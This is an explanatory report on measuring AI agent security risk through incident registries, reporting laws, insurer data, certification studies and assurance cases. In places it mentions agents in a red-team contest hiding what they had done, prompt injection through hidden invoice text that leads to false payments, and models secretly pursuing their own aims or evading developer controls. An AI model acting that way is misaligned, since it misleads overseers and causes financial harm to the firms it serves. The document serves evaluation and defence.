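The OECD's monitor, which gathers news stories automatically, listed about 19,565 "incidents & hazards" in early December 2026, up from about 17,000 in mid-September. Hazards are things that could plausibly lead to harm, so publishing a warning about agents can raise the total. For example, the entry *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents* (2026) covers research on how few agent developers disclose their safety practices. According to its explanation, nobody has reported any direct harm.

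*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates harm from warnings. It contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that its finder reported | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

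Overall, 38% of the records involve harm. If researchers published another 487 harmless demonstrations, that share would fall to 19% without agents becoming any safer.

The same problem can produce a false pattern that looks like a strong argument for human approval. Among the 336 records in which an agent built on generative AI took the action, the share with harm rises from 8% for simple assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. Most of this difference arises because 76 of the 83 records on assistants are vulnerability reports or demonstrations, which seldom involve harm, compared with 26 of the 59 on autonomous agents. Among the remaining records, harm occurred in 6 of 7 cases with assistants and 30 of 33 with autonomous agents.

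Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent security, state that none of their counts can estimate how often agents cause harm or whether controls work. People seldom report when a control works, and the sources for 390 of the 487 records do not say how the controls performed. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the registry's website, states that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, adds that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A small firm's unpublicized $20,000 loss is unlikely to appear in any of them.

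None of these databases records exposure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes estimating rates by dividing counts by some measure of usage, correcting for late reports, and adjusting for public attention with data on Google searches. For example, if past records show that 60% of incidents reach the database within three months, 30 entries from the latest quarter suggest about 50 incidents. This correction accounts only for incidents that someone will eventually report.

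### Reports to governments and disclosures by laboratories

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The National Law Review gives as examples a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and deception by a model that gets around its developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. A false payment falls far below that threshold. Even the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a hearing in August 2026. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that state reporting laws arguably did not apply to it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

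The public cannot count the reports that do arrive, because California's SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests. The first annual summary, which will be anonymised, is due on 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort incident information among the choices California faces in implementing the law, and says that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

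The EU's AI Act also includes duties to report serious incidents, though not all are in force yet. They apply to providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models. An invoice agent is probably neither, so official European figures are unlikely to cover it.

That leaves what laboratories choose to publish. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in it days later. Such disclosures can be detailed, but comparing raw counts penalises candour, because a laboratory that publishes three incidents looks worse than one that publishes none. Counts also need a denominator. AISI's figure of 10 out of 122 runs is a rate, but it applies only to that hacking exercise.

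### Insurers' claims and vendors' surveys

Insurers demand evidence before paying claims and know how many policies they have sold, so they should have better figures. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that in March 2026 more than 90% of their exposure to agent risk was in "silent coverage", older policies that may cover AI losses even though the premiums don't account for them. An insurer could cover the loss from a false invoice under a cyber policy without recording that an agent paid the invoice. Insurers also tend not to share their data, and many lawsuits end in private settlements.

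The same report attempts a rate from public data. Between 2023 and 2025, its index of AI incidents grew 3.77-fold and its index of usage grew 19.26-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%:

3.77 ÷ 19.26 ≈ 0.20

The incident index combines news reports, lawsuits, banned accounts and other moderation figures, while the usage index combines numbers of users, messages, spending and the volume of text that models process. The report also compares OpenAI's moderation figures with its message numbers. Moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while daily messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. The fall of 80% over two years is equivalent to about 56% a year. The report claims only the direction of the change, and AI may well have become safer per use, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on which measure of incidents is divided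 by which measure of usage.

Surveys by security vendors are weaker still. Suppose a vendor announces that 60% of firms "had an agent security incident" last year. The vendor sells more if that number is high. One firm may have answered yes because of a blocked email and another because of a million-dollar theft. Firms that had an incident are also more likely to respond. If they were three times as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be 33%. The vendor didn't ask how many agents each firm ran.

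Vendor tallies need the same caution. Digital Applied's *AI Incidents H1 2026 Retrospective* (2026) advertises more than fifty incidents "in six months", but it came out on 15 May, with six weeks of the half-year left.

### When the count and the harm move apart

A firm's own records can mislead too, even with a clear definition and a known exposure. Many frameworks include better monitoring, which finds incidents the firm used to miss. In this invented example, the framework halves the harm and the records show an increase of 60%:

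| | Year before the framework | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| False payments | 40 | 20 |
| Share the firm detects | 25% | 80% |
| Incidents on record | 10 | 16 |

A manager who judged the framework by the last row would cancel it.

Concealed attacks can cause the opposite error, making a framework look more effective than it is. Suppose that 12 of an agent's 20 false payments are clumsy enough for someone to notice and the other 8 never come to light. A framework that stops 10 of the 12 and none of the 8 cuts recorded incidents by 83%, from 12 to 2, but cuts actual false payments by only half, from 20 to 10. This is a realistic worry because agents in the 2026 red-team contest often hid what they had done. Stolen data can also be harder to detect than a missed payment, because an unpaid supplier will eventually complain, but a customer whose invoices a criminal has copied may never find out.

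*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages an incident must pass to be counted in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. If 70% of the incidents that reached each stage passed it, only 12% would enter the database (0.7⁶).

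The firm can count nearly all false payments by comparing its payments with its suppliers' statements before and after it installs the framework. This works even if neither the agent nor the framework detected them.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Before the company had explained how, a commentator warned that the theft signalled a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*).

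Binance published its account on 3 November. The attack began in June, and the hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers. On 20 October, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach more engineers' computers. They then drained the money through a third engineer's computer.

Ori Segal, who runs a security company, described the other steps in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, including a poisoned software package manager, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Segal thought the new element was that the victim had AI. Landymore (2026) gives a third description in the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*,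 which attributes the hack to staff letting AI write their code.

Whether an analyst counts Binance as an agent incident could affect the total cost more than all other incidents combined. If the others cost $50 million in a year, including Binance would multiply the total by 127 but add only one to the number of incidents. Someone selling protection for agents has an obvious reason to include it.

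A buyer can learn more by asking which control would have stopped the theft. Tighter limits on the AI tool would have closed one route to the engineers' computers, but the attackers may have had others. Narrower deployment permissions might have stopped them at the last step, however they got in. So the case is some evidence for restricting internal AI tools, and better evidence for narrowing deployment permissions, an ordinary control that a framework designed only for agents might leave out.

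Analysts can handle disputed cases by calculating how much the result changes when those cases are reclassified. Kumar and colleagues record whether an agent acted, was the target, or produced something that a person then acted on, and they mark 113 records as debatable. Among the records in which an agent acted, 33% involve harm. Reclassifying the debatable records could move that share as low as 27% or as high as 42%.

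### How many incidents a comparison needs

Suppose a supplier has 50 customers, each of which has run one protected agent for a year without an incident. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as:

3 ÷ 50 = 0.06 incidents per agent-year

Whether this clean record supports the framework depends on how often unprotected agents have incidents. If each has 0.2 a year on average, 50 of them would average 10, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. If each has 0.05, the chance is 8%, so the customers might have had no incidents even without the framework.

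Showing that a framework halves the rate takes more data. Take two groups with equal exposure, and suppose the comparison group averages *n* incidents and the protected group *n*/2. If incidents are independent, the variance of each count equals its average, so the difference between the counts has a standard deviation of √(1.5*n*). Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For that, the average difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations:

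*n*/2 = 2.8 × √(1.5*n*), so *n* = 2.8² × 6 ≈ 47

Other common approximations give between 46 and 49. At 0.2 incidents per agent-year, 47 incidents take about 240 agent-years, and the protected group needs the same number of agent-years. A firm with one agent in each group would need about 240 years. A supplier with 240 customers, with one agent each, could finish in a year if it found 240 similar firms without the framework willing to share their records.

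| True reduction | Incidents needed in the comparison group | Agent-years needed in each group, at 0.2 incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 220 | about 1,100 |
| 50% | about 47 | about 240 |
| 80% | about 15 to 18 | about 75 to 90 |

These figures are optimistic, because frauds tend to come in batches. If every gang that finds a weakness uses it three times, detecting a halving takes three times as many incidents, or about 700 agent-years in each group.

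More data will not help if the two groups detect different shares of their incidents. Suppose firms without the framework detect 40% of their incidents and firms with it detect 80%. If the framework cuts the true rate from 0.2 to 0.1 incidents per agent-year, both groups will still record a rate of 0.08, and a study of 10,000 agent-years would produce a precise but wrong estimate of no effect.

### Near misses and blocked actions

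Few buyers can wait for hundreds of agent-years, so they may prefer to count near misses, in which an attack or error gets part of the way but causes no harm. If there are 20 near misses for every loss, a baseline of 0.2 losses a year corresponds to 4 near misses a year, and each group needs about 12 agent-years to detect a halving of the near-miss rate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging failures caught before the system carries them out, and getting the data from the organisations that run the systems.

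NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses for decades. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes such schemes as highly effective at improving safety. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, NASA says the reports cannot be used to estimate how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common. One pilot's report can reveal a badly placed switch, but it doesn't show how many other pilots had the same problem and didn't report it.

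Software can log an agent's near misses without relying on anyone's honesty, but the firm has to choose at what point to count them. A rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts turns losses into near misses, so near misses rise as harm falls. To test a filter on incoming email, the firm should count every payment order the agent writes to an unknown account, whether or not the rule later blocks it. Agents with and without the framework need the same rule and the same logging, preferably outside the framework, since the agents without it would otherwise have no log to compare.

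Counts of blocked actions are the easiest to inflate. A filter that stops every email containing the word "bank" will block thousands, most of them harmless. If an agent repeats a refused payment fifty times, a dashboard may show fifty blocked attacks. A buyer can ask the supplier to count each email once, then have someone check a random sample of 200 blocks to see how many were real attacks.

Near-miss counts can also be too low. A supplier can reduce them by refusing requests before they reach the logging point, and a manager whose bonus depends on a clean record can discourage staff from reporting. Segal describes a similar problem with fake job interviews, since an employee who reports one has to admit to looking for another job. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but advises companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone for reporting.

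The firm can plant harmless false orders at random times to check what share of near misses its log catches. It has to repeat the check in both groups, because a framework that changes what the log catches will change the count even if just as many near misses occur.

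## Whether certified organisations suffer fewer losses

Firms that run AI agents do not yet have enough loss records to show whether those with a security framework lose less. Ordinary cybersecurity has longer records. Britain's main example is Cyber Essentials, a government scheme that has certified organisations since 2014 for having five basic kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can use which accounts, malware protection, and prompt security updates. An organisation earns the basic certificate by completing a questionnaire, which an assessor checks. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent tester also checks a sample of its systems. Certificates last a year.

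### The 92% figure

In October 2024 the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that certified organisations were 92% less likely than others to make a claim on their insurance. Clark said the government had always believed that the scheme improved security, and "we can now prove that it does".

An earlier version of the figure was 80%, based on claims made in 2022. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a study for the government's science and technology department, reports that this figure came from comparing certified and uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy. Both groups could therefore claim for the same kinds of loss, but they may have differed in size, trade or carefulness.

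Anne W writes in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a post from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that the 92% comes from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. Neither Clark nor Anne W gives the number of claims or explains how the insurer chose the two groups. According to *Cyber Liability Insurance*, published by IASME, the company that runs the scheme, the free cover is only for UK organisations with a turnover below £20 million and pays at most £25,000. If the 92% is based on this policy, it does not show how large companies fare.

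Certified firms get the policy free, so uncertified firms with the same policy presumably paid for it. Firms that paid will probably remember they are insured, and may have bought the policy because they expected trouble, while firms that received it with a certificate may forget to claim. Hardly any of the organisations in DSIT's survey gave the insurance as their main reason for getting certified.

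The two groups may also have differed before anyone was certified. A difference in outcomes caused by such earlier differences is called a selection effect. In this invented example, the certificate has no effect, and each year 1 in 1,000 careful firms and 10 in 1,000 careless firms make a claim.

| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms that are careful | 90% | 20% |
| Claims per 1,000 firms | 1.9 | 8.2 |

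In this example, certified firms make 77% fewer claims. If they also forget to make half of the claims they could, the figure rises to 88%. The example produces reductions this large only when firms differ greatly, so the real scheme probably does prevent some losses, but the 92% figure does not show how many.

The rise from 80% to 92% is also odd. It implies that, for every 100 claims by uncertified firms, claims by a similar number of certified firms fell from 20 to 8, a 60% drop within a few years. Yet Anne W says the basic set of controls has stayed the same since the scheme began. Certified firms may have become better at applying them, but a small number of claims or a change in who bought the policy could also produce the rise.

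### What the 2024 evaluation compared

For the evaluation, the consultancy Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one, but the evaluation did not compare how often attackers succeeded against the two groups. According to the methods chapter, successful attacks may be rare and organisations may not want to disclose them, so the evaluation "uses other measures to examine impact".

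Most of those measures are opinions. For example, 82% of the scheme's users were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. But opinions did not separate the groups very well. Among users, 96% agreed that their whole organisation took cyber security seriously, as did 94% of organisations that had never been certified. DSIT suggests that the uncertified organisations were overconfident, which may be true, but certified organisations can be overconfident too. If confidence is treated as evidence for the scheme among users but as a bias among everyone else, no answer to the survey could count against the scheme.

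The researchers weighted the second group to resemble the first in size and location, but could not match them more closely. They reached the users largely through the firms that had certified them, and most of the others by telephone. Only 6% of the organisations they rang took part.

The evaluation's closest measure to an incident count comes from earlier research by Britain Thinks, and it seems to favour uncertified organisations. Half of the scheme's users said someone had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never been certified. Better detection could explain this, as with the framework that halved false payments while the number recorded rose. One large non-governmental organisation told the evaluators it had seen "an increase in incidents, but a decrease in those that are getting through". Organisations that attract more attacks may also be more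 likely to seek a certificate.

Clark also claimed that organisations which require certificates from their suppliers have fewer incidents involving those suppliers. In the evaluation published the same day, only 8% of users said they had noticed such a reduction, and 57% found it too difficult to judge.

### Who gets certified, and why

Users also rated how fully they would have adopted each kind of control if they had never been certified. The average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If they are right, certificates may prevent few losses even though the controls work well. Suppose that the controls cut a firm's losses by 80%, and that 85% of certified firms would have had them anyway. For every £100 that these firms would lose with no controls, they would lose £32 without the scheme and £20 with it:

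0.85 × £20 + 0.15 × £100 = £32

The controls then reduce losses by 80%, but the scheme reduces them by only 38%. DSIT points out that users may have overstated what they would have done without the scheme, which is easy to do in hindsight.

Their reasons for joining suggest a weaker selection effect, because a firm that gets certified when a government department insists on it need not be unusually careful. The most common main reason was that a contract required the certificate (35%), and another 17% named a customer's requirement. Only 16% joined mainly to improve their security.

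A firm that wins government contracts may still differ in other ways, such as having better IT staff than one that does not. Of the scheme's users, 26% also held the security standard ISO 27001, compared with 11% of the other group. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* put certified firms at fewer than 1% of eligible organisations in 2024. Take-up has since grown to a record 61,430 certificates in a year, according to *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026). In early 2023 the scheme covered 31% of large companies but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. The few very small firms with a certificate therefore probably differed from the rest in more than the security measures it requires.

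The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page and the NCSC both attribute the 92% figure to organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place". An insurer can easily see who has a certificate, but 12% of the never-certified organisations in the survey said they met all the controls without one. If they were right, comparing certified with uncertified organisations understates the effect of the controls.

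### Using mandates and discounts to remove the selection effect

A contract requirement gives researchers an opportunity, because the customer decides when it starts. Suppose a government department announces that from next January its suppliers will need a certificate. A researcher could then take four steps:

1. List every firm that was supplying the department before the announcement.
2. Find firms of similar size and trade whose customers do not ask for a certificate.
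3. Count losses in both groups for several years before and after the rule begins.
4. Subtract the second group's change from the first group's.

With invented figures, the result might be:

| Losses a year per 100 firms | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers under the new rule | 6.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Similar firms without it | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −2.0 |

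Attacks became more common in these years, so the suppliers would probably have had 6.5 losses without the rule. The rule cut their losses by 31%. A researcher who looked only at the suppliers would have reported 25%, and one who compared the two groups only after the rule took effect would have reported 18%.

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. The researcher can check this against the earlier years, when the two groups' losses should have risen and fallen together. The researcher also has to keep counting suppliers that refused to get certified and lost their contracts. Otherwise the first group would gradually lose its weakest firms and seem to improve. Since certified firms notice more attacks, the count should include only losses that any firm would notice, such as a week out of business.

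DSIT's evaluators considered surveying organisations before and after certification, but chose a single comparison survey partly because it was quicker. New requirements may make a before-and-after study possible. When Clark spoke, a group of large banks and building societies had just agreed to explore a bigger role for Cyber Essentials in checking their suppliers. If they introduce requirements on different dates, suppliers to the institutions that start later could serve as a comparison group for suppliers to those that start earlier.

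Discounts can be even more useful if chance decides who gets them. DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) announced 75% off the certificate for small and medium-sized firms. More than 230 companies that have signed a government pledge will also be able to refer smaller suppliers for free certification. Suppose these companies had 40,000 interested suppliers, and drew lots to offer free places to half of them. Over the next year, 40% of the firms with an offer get certified and 10% of the others do. Losses hit 3.4% of the first group and 4.0% of the second. The offer led to certification for an extra 30% of firms, so for those firms the certificate lowered the chance of a loss by:

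(4.0 − 3.4) ÷ 0.30 = 2 percentage points

Careful firms are equally common in both groups because the groups were chosen by lottery. The calculation fails if the offer prevents losses other than through certification. In the real programme, some suppliers will also get a free security adviser, who might help a firm that never completes its certificate.

### Why 98.5% of vulnerabilities is not 98.5% of attacks

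The evaluation's technical evidence comes from paper exercises. In *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019), Such and colleagues drew 200 known software vulnerabilities at random from a list of ten thousand. According to Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), they then identified 137 that could affect four hypothetical companies. They judged that the Cyber Essentials controls would fully mitigate 69% of these, partly mitigate 29%, and do nothing about 1.5%, which means the controls would at least partly mitigate 98.5%.

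That is about 95 vulnerabilities dealt with, 40 partly dealt with and 2 left open. Attackers don't spread their efforts evenly, and Woods and Seymour cite an estimate that only about 5% of vulnerabilities are ever exploited. If 1,000 attacks were spread evenly over all 137 vulnerabilities, about 15 would target the two left open. If 300 targeted those two instead, the controls would do nothing about 30% of attacks, although the list of vulnerabilities had not changed.

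The exercise also assumed that firms install security updates promptly, but many do not. An earlier study by Such and colleagues (2015) found that the controls mitigated 99% of 200 vulnerabilities and that none would be mitigated without them. Few firms have no controls at all, so this comparison overstates how useful the certificate would be to most firms.

The exercise is still a good way to check that the five controls address common technical flaws. Coverage claims for agent frameworks are similar, and a supplier that turns one into a percentage of attacks stopped has made up the percentage.

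### Eighteen studies of real organisations

Woods and Seymour looked for studies of real organisations facing real attackers that measured firm-level outcomes, such as insurance claims. They found 18, 11 of them from industry. The studies measured too many different things for their results to be combined into one number, so they looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

The two that did were hardening and installing security updates quickly. Hardening means reducing what an attacker can reach, for example by closing network connections and switching off features that nobody needs. The insurer Coalition found that customers with even one serious unfixed vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those using software its maker no longer updated were 3.69 times as likely.

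This last result supports an account in the Cyber Essentials evaluation. A large company said the scheme had alerted it to 500 or 600 machines that had reached the end of their supported life and that nobody would otherwise have been watching. Certification exposed a specific weakness in this case, and separate data link a similar weakness to claims. Together, these are better evidence of how the scheme could reduce losses than users' confidence in it is.

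Multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, produced the most puzzling results. In a study of Microsoft accounts, it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. But it ranked last among the eleven controls that the insurance broker Marsh compared across organisations. The table gives six of Marsh's results, and the right-hand column converts each ratio into a percentage.

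| Control | Times less likely to make a claim | Fewer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | 82% |
| Strict management of administrators' accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring of individual computers | 2.23 | 55% |
| Security training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| Multi-factor login | 1.44 | 31% |

Patchy installation of multi-factor login could explain much of the gap. Suppose a firm has 200 accounts, and attackers have a 2% chance of getting into each one in a year. Without multi-factor login, the chance of at least one break-in is 98%. If the firm protects all 200 accounts and the risk to each falls by 99%, the chance drops to 4%. If it misses ten accounts, the chance is 21%, and higher if attackers look for those ten. Woods and Seymour also suggest that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. In a Google study, login checks that used a person's own device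 stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones.

Marsh tested each control separately, but firms that do one thing well tend to do others well too. If the six effects were independent, a firm with all six controls would be about 144 times less likely to make a claim than a firm with none, which is hard to believe. Another study in the review shows how to spot this problem. It found that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor login has no obvious effect on whether a firm can restore its files, so the difference more likely arises because firms that use it are better prepared in general.

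Researchers can use the same check on any framework by choosing an outcome the framework could not affect, such as the number of laptops staff leave on trains, and comparing adopters with non-adopters. If adopters also do better on that outcome, something other than the framework probably explains part of their security advantage.

The review concludes that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, and that rules requiring particular controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The first claim fits the evidence on updates, where speed matters, and the gap between the findings for accounts and those for organisations. It fits Marsh's best result less well, because Marsh asked only a general question about whether firms used hardening techniques. The second claim seems too strong, because a rule can specify how quickly to install updates or which accounts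 need a second login step, and an inspector can check both.

Much of the data came from companies with something to sell, and both account studies used the vendor's own records. But the insurers' evidence mostly supports careful maintenance, which an IT team can do without buying another product.

### An audit study with a weak 8.5%

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 allows a comparison between self-assessment and outside audit, because managers of companies listed in the US must report on their own financial controls (section 302) and outside auditors must review those controls (section 404). Westland (2018), in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, estimated that companies with a favourable audit went 8.5% longer between breaches, and those whose managers reported effective controls went 2.9% longer. This would suggest that an outside audit gives investors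 about three times as much information as a self-assessment.

The data cannot support that claim. They contain 213 reported breaches at 184 of 3,398 companies over about a decade, and Westland cites industry estimates that firms disclose only 3% to 30% of breaches. About 95% of the listed companies had no recorded breach, so the study had no observed interval for them, and the model assumed an average of 3,651 days until their next breach.

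The 8.5% difference is an estimated 175 days on a baseline of 2,048, with a standard error of 120 days, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from 60 days shorter to 410 days longer. Its direction is also unclear, because the regression table lists the effect as minus 175 days and the next table lists it as plus 175. The share of variation the model explains is given as about two thirds in the text but 0.66% in the table. Westland also could not establish whether weak controls led to breaches or breaches led auditors to find weak controls.

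A worked example in the paper overstates the saving from less frequent breaches, which matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for an audit. It assumes a $100 million breach every 2,048 days and calculates that an extra 175 days between breaches would save $8.5 million a year. The average yearly cost would actually fall from $17.8 million to $16.4 million, a saving of about $1.4 million. That is less than the $1.7 million a year that the paper gives as the average cost of complying with section 404. The audits may be worth the money anyway, because they exist mainly to keep financial accounts honest.

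### What carries over to agents

An agent runs on ordinary computers, which criminals can attack in ordinary ways. *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations came through four routes: applications open to the internet, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and remote-access services. An attacker who steals an administrator's password does not need to trick the agent with text hidden in an invoice. A supplier's Cyber Essentials certificate is therefore some evidence about the security of the systems around an agent, but much weaker evidence about the agent itself.

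| Cyber Essentials control | Against a break-in to the agent's server | Against hidden text in an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Blocks many connections | Lets the email through, as it should |
| Secure settings | Remove easy ways in | Help if they include removing tools the agent does not need |
| Limits on accounts | Restrict what a thief can do | Help if the agent's account cannot pay strangers |
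| Protection against malicious software | Stops known malicious programs | Finds no program to stop |
| Security updates | Close known holes | Do not teach the model to ignore instructions |

Hardening probably carries over best to agents, because removing a tool the agent does not need works the same way as closing an unused network connection. The 5.58 figure does not apply to agents, since it describes Marsh's clients and also reflects whatever else they did well.

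How quickly an organisation updates is a less reliable guide, because quick updates make sense for the software around the agent, but a new model needs new tests before it is adopted.

The results for multi-factor login suggest that protection measured on one agent may not extend to a whole firm. A framework may stop 99% of attacks on the agent that testers examined but do much less for a firm that has connected only 37 of its 40 agents. A buyer can ask a supplier how many of a typical customer's agents the framework covers and who checks this.

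Comparisons built around mandates could work for agents with little change. Suppose a large retailer decides to require an AIUC-1 certificate for its suppliers' invoice agents from next year. It could ask those suppliers, and a similar group outside the rule, to start checking their payments against bank records now. The retailer would then have a year of loss data for both groups by the time the rule takes effect.

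## Reaching a verdict from mixed evidence

A buyer may end up with a certificate, a coverage table, some test results and a record of incidents. These measure different things, so she cannot average them, and they may contradict each other. An assurance case can help her combine them. It is a written argument that ties a claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions behind that claim.

### The parts of an assurance case

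Suppose the firm with 400,000 invoices a year is considering a fictional framework called Harbour. A search of last year's mail turned up 200 hidden instructions, and each success would cost about $20,000. Harbour's supplier makes this top claim:

> Over the next twelve months, the firm's expected loss from false payments will be at most $160,000, with the invoice agent and Harbour as configured on 1 January.

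The case splits the top claim into sub-claims. Each has its own evidence, assumptions, and defeaters, the engineering term for doubts. Below, a "skilled attempt" means an email as well designed as one from a professional tester.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 4% of skilled attempts succeed | An adaptive test | Criminals are no better than the testers | The testers never tried attachments |
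| At most 200 skilled attempts arrive | Last year's mail | Next year will be similar | Criminals learn that an agent now pays the invoices |
| A success costs $20,000 on average | Past invoices | Staff notice before a second payment | The agent pays the false account every month |
| Outsiders have no other route to a false payment | A list of attack paths | Nobody has connected another tool | A plug-in can also order payments |

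Multiplying the figures in the first three sub-claims gives $160,000. The fourth covers money lost by other routes, which the multiplication leaves out. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend writing sub-claims that, if all true, guarantee the top claim, because gaps are then easier to find.

They also distinguish two kinds of defeater. One contradicts the claim, as a bank record of $300,000 in false payments would. The other only removes a reason for believing it. If the testers turn out to have used an older model, for example, the agent may still be safe, but their test is no longer evidence that it is.

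Small doubts add up quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through part of an argument with seven components and found that each needed 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall. If the buyer is 70% sure of the first sub-claim about Harbour and 90% sure of each of the others, and her doubts are independent, the whole argument holds with a probability of 51%:

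0.70 × 0.90³ ≈ 0.51

The top claim could still be true even if the argument fails, for instance if 5% of attempts succeed but only 100 arrive. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite a review of 12 methods for calculating such confidence, all of which could give implausible results. So the 51% is most useful for showing her which sub-claim to work on first.

### Where the method comes from

Safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, spread through British industry after disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces their structure to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s described how ordinary arguments link data to a claim and allow for exceptions. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard turned his account into working methods,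 according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020).

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases now appear in the safety policies of leading AI developers and in international research agendas.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example, a draft case for a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The top claim is that, over three months, the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, which includes any death or a loss above $10 million. The case allots half of that risk to harm involving human malice, a quarter to the agent's mistakes, and a quarter to its secret pursuit of its own aims. The draft also lists 18 defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, including that nobody has shown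 where the 1 in 10,000 target came from. Most of the evidence does not exist yet, so the case supports only a decision to keep working on it.

### Why someone else should write the counter-case

In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had produced a safety case for the aircraft at a cost of several hundred thousand pounds. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in Hawkins). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he says that 40% of the risks in it, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. Hardly anyone at the aircraft's home base knew the document existed.

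Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case method itself is at fault. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people can always make a case that something is safe, and that someone who sets out to prove it will notice mainly the evidence in favour. She also says the Nimrod inquiry put primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. That overstates the inquiry's finding, since Haddon-Cave lists the outsourced safety case as one of seven factors and still calls safety cases "invaluable". But he agrees that people tend to use them to argue that equipment is safe instead of asking why it might not be.

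The usual reply is to have someone else argue the opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a different team write a counter-case, which needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare this to a court, where the prosecution's bias offsets the defence's. One of Leveson's own examples supports the reply. Reviewers with no stake in a missile defence system found so many ways it could launch by accident that its deployment was delayed six months.

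Reviewers have tried this on a real AI safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, partly because it lacked the stealth of the most capable humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people set out to show that the system was unsafe and spent about four person-months reviewing the argument. They found cases in which a single bad change caused enormous harm without any stealth. In 2012, for example, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

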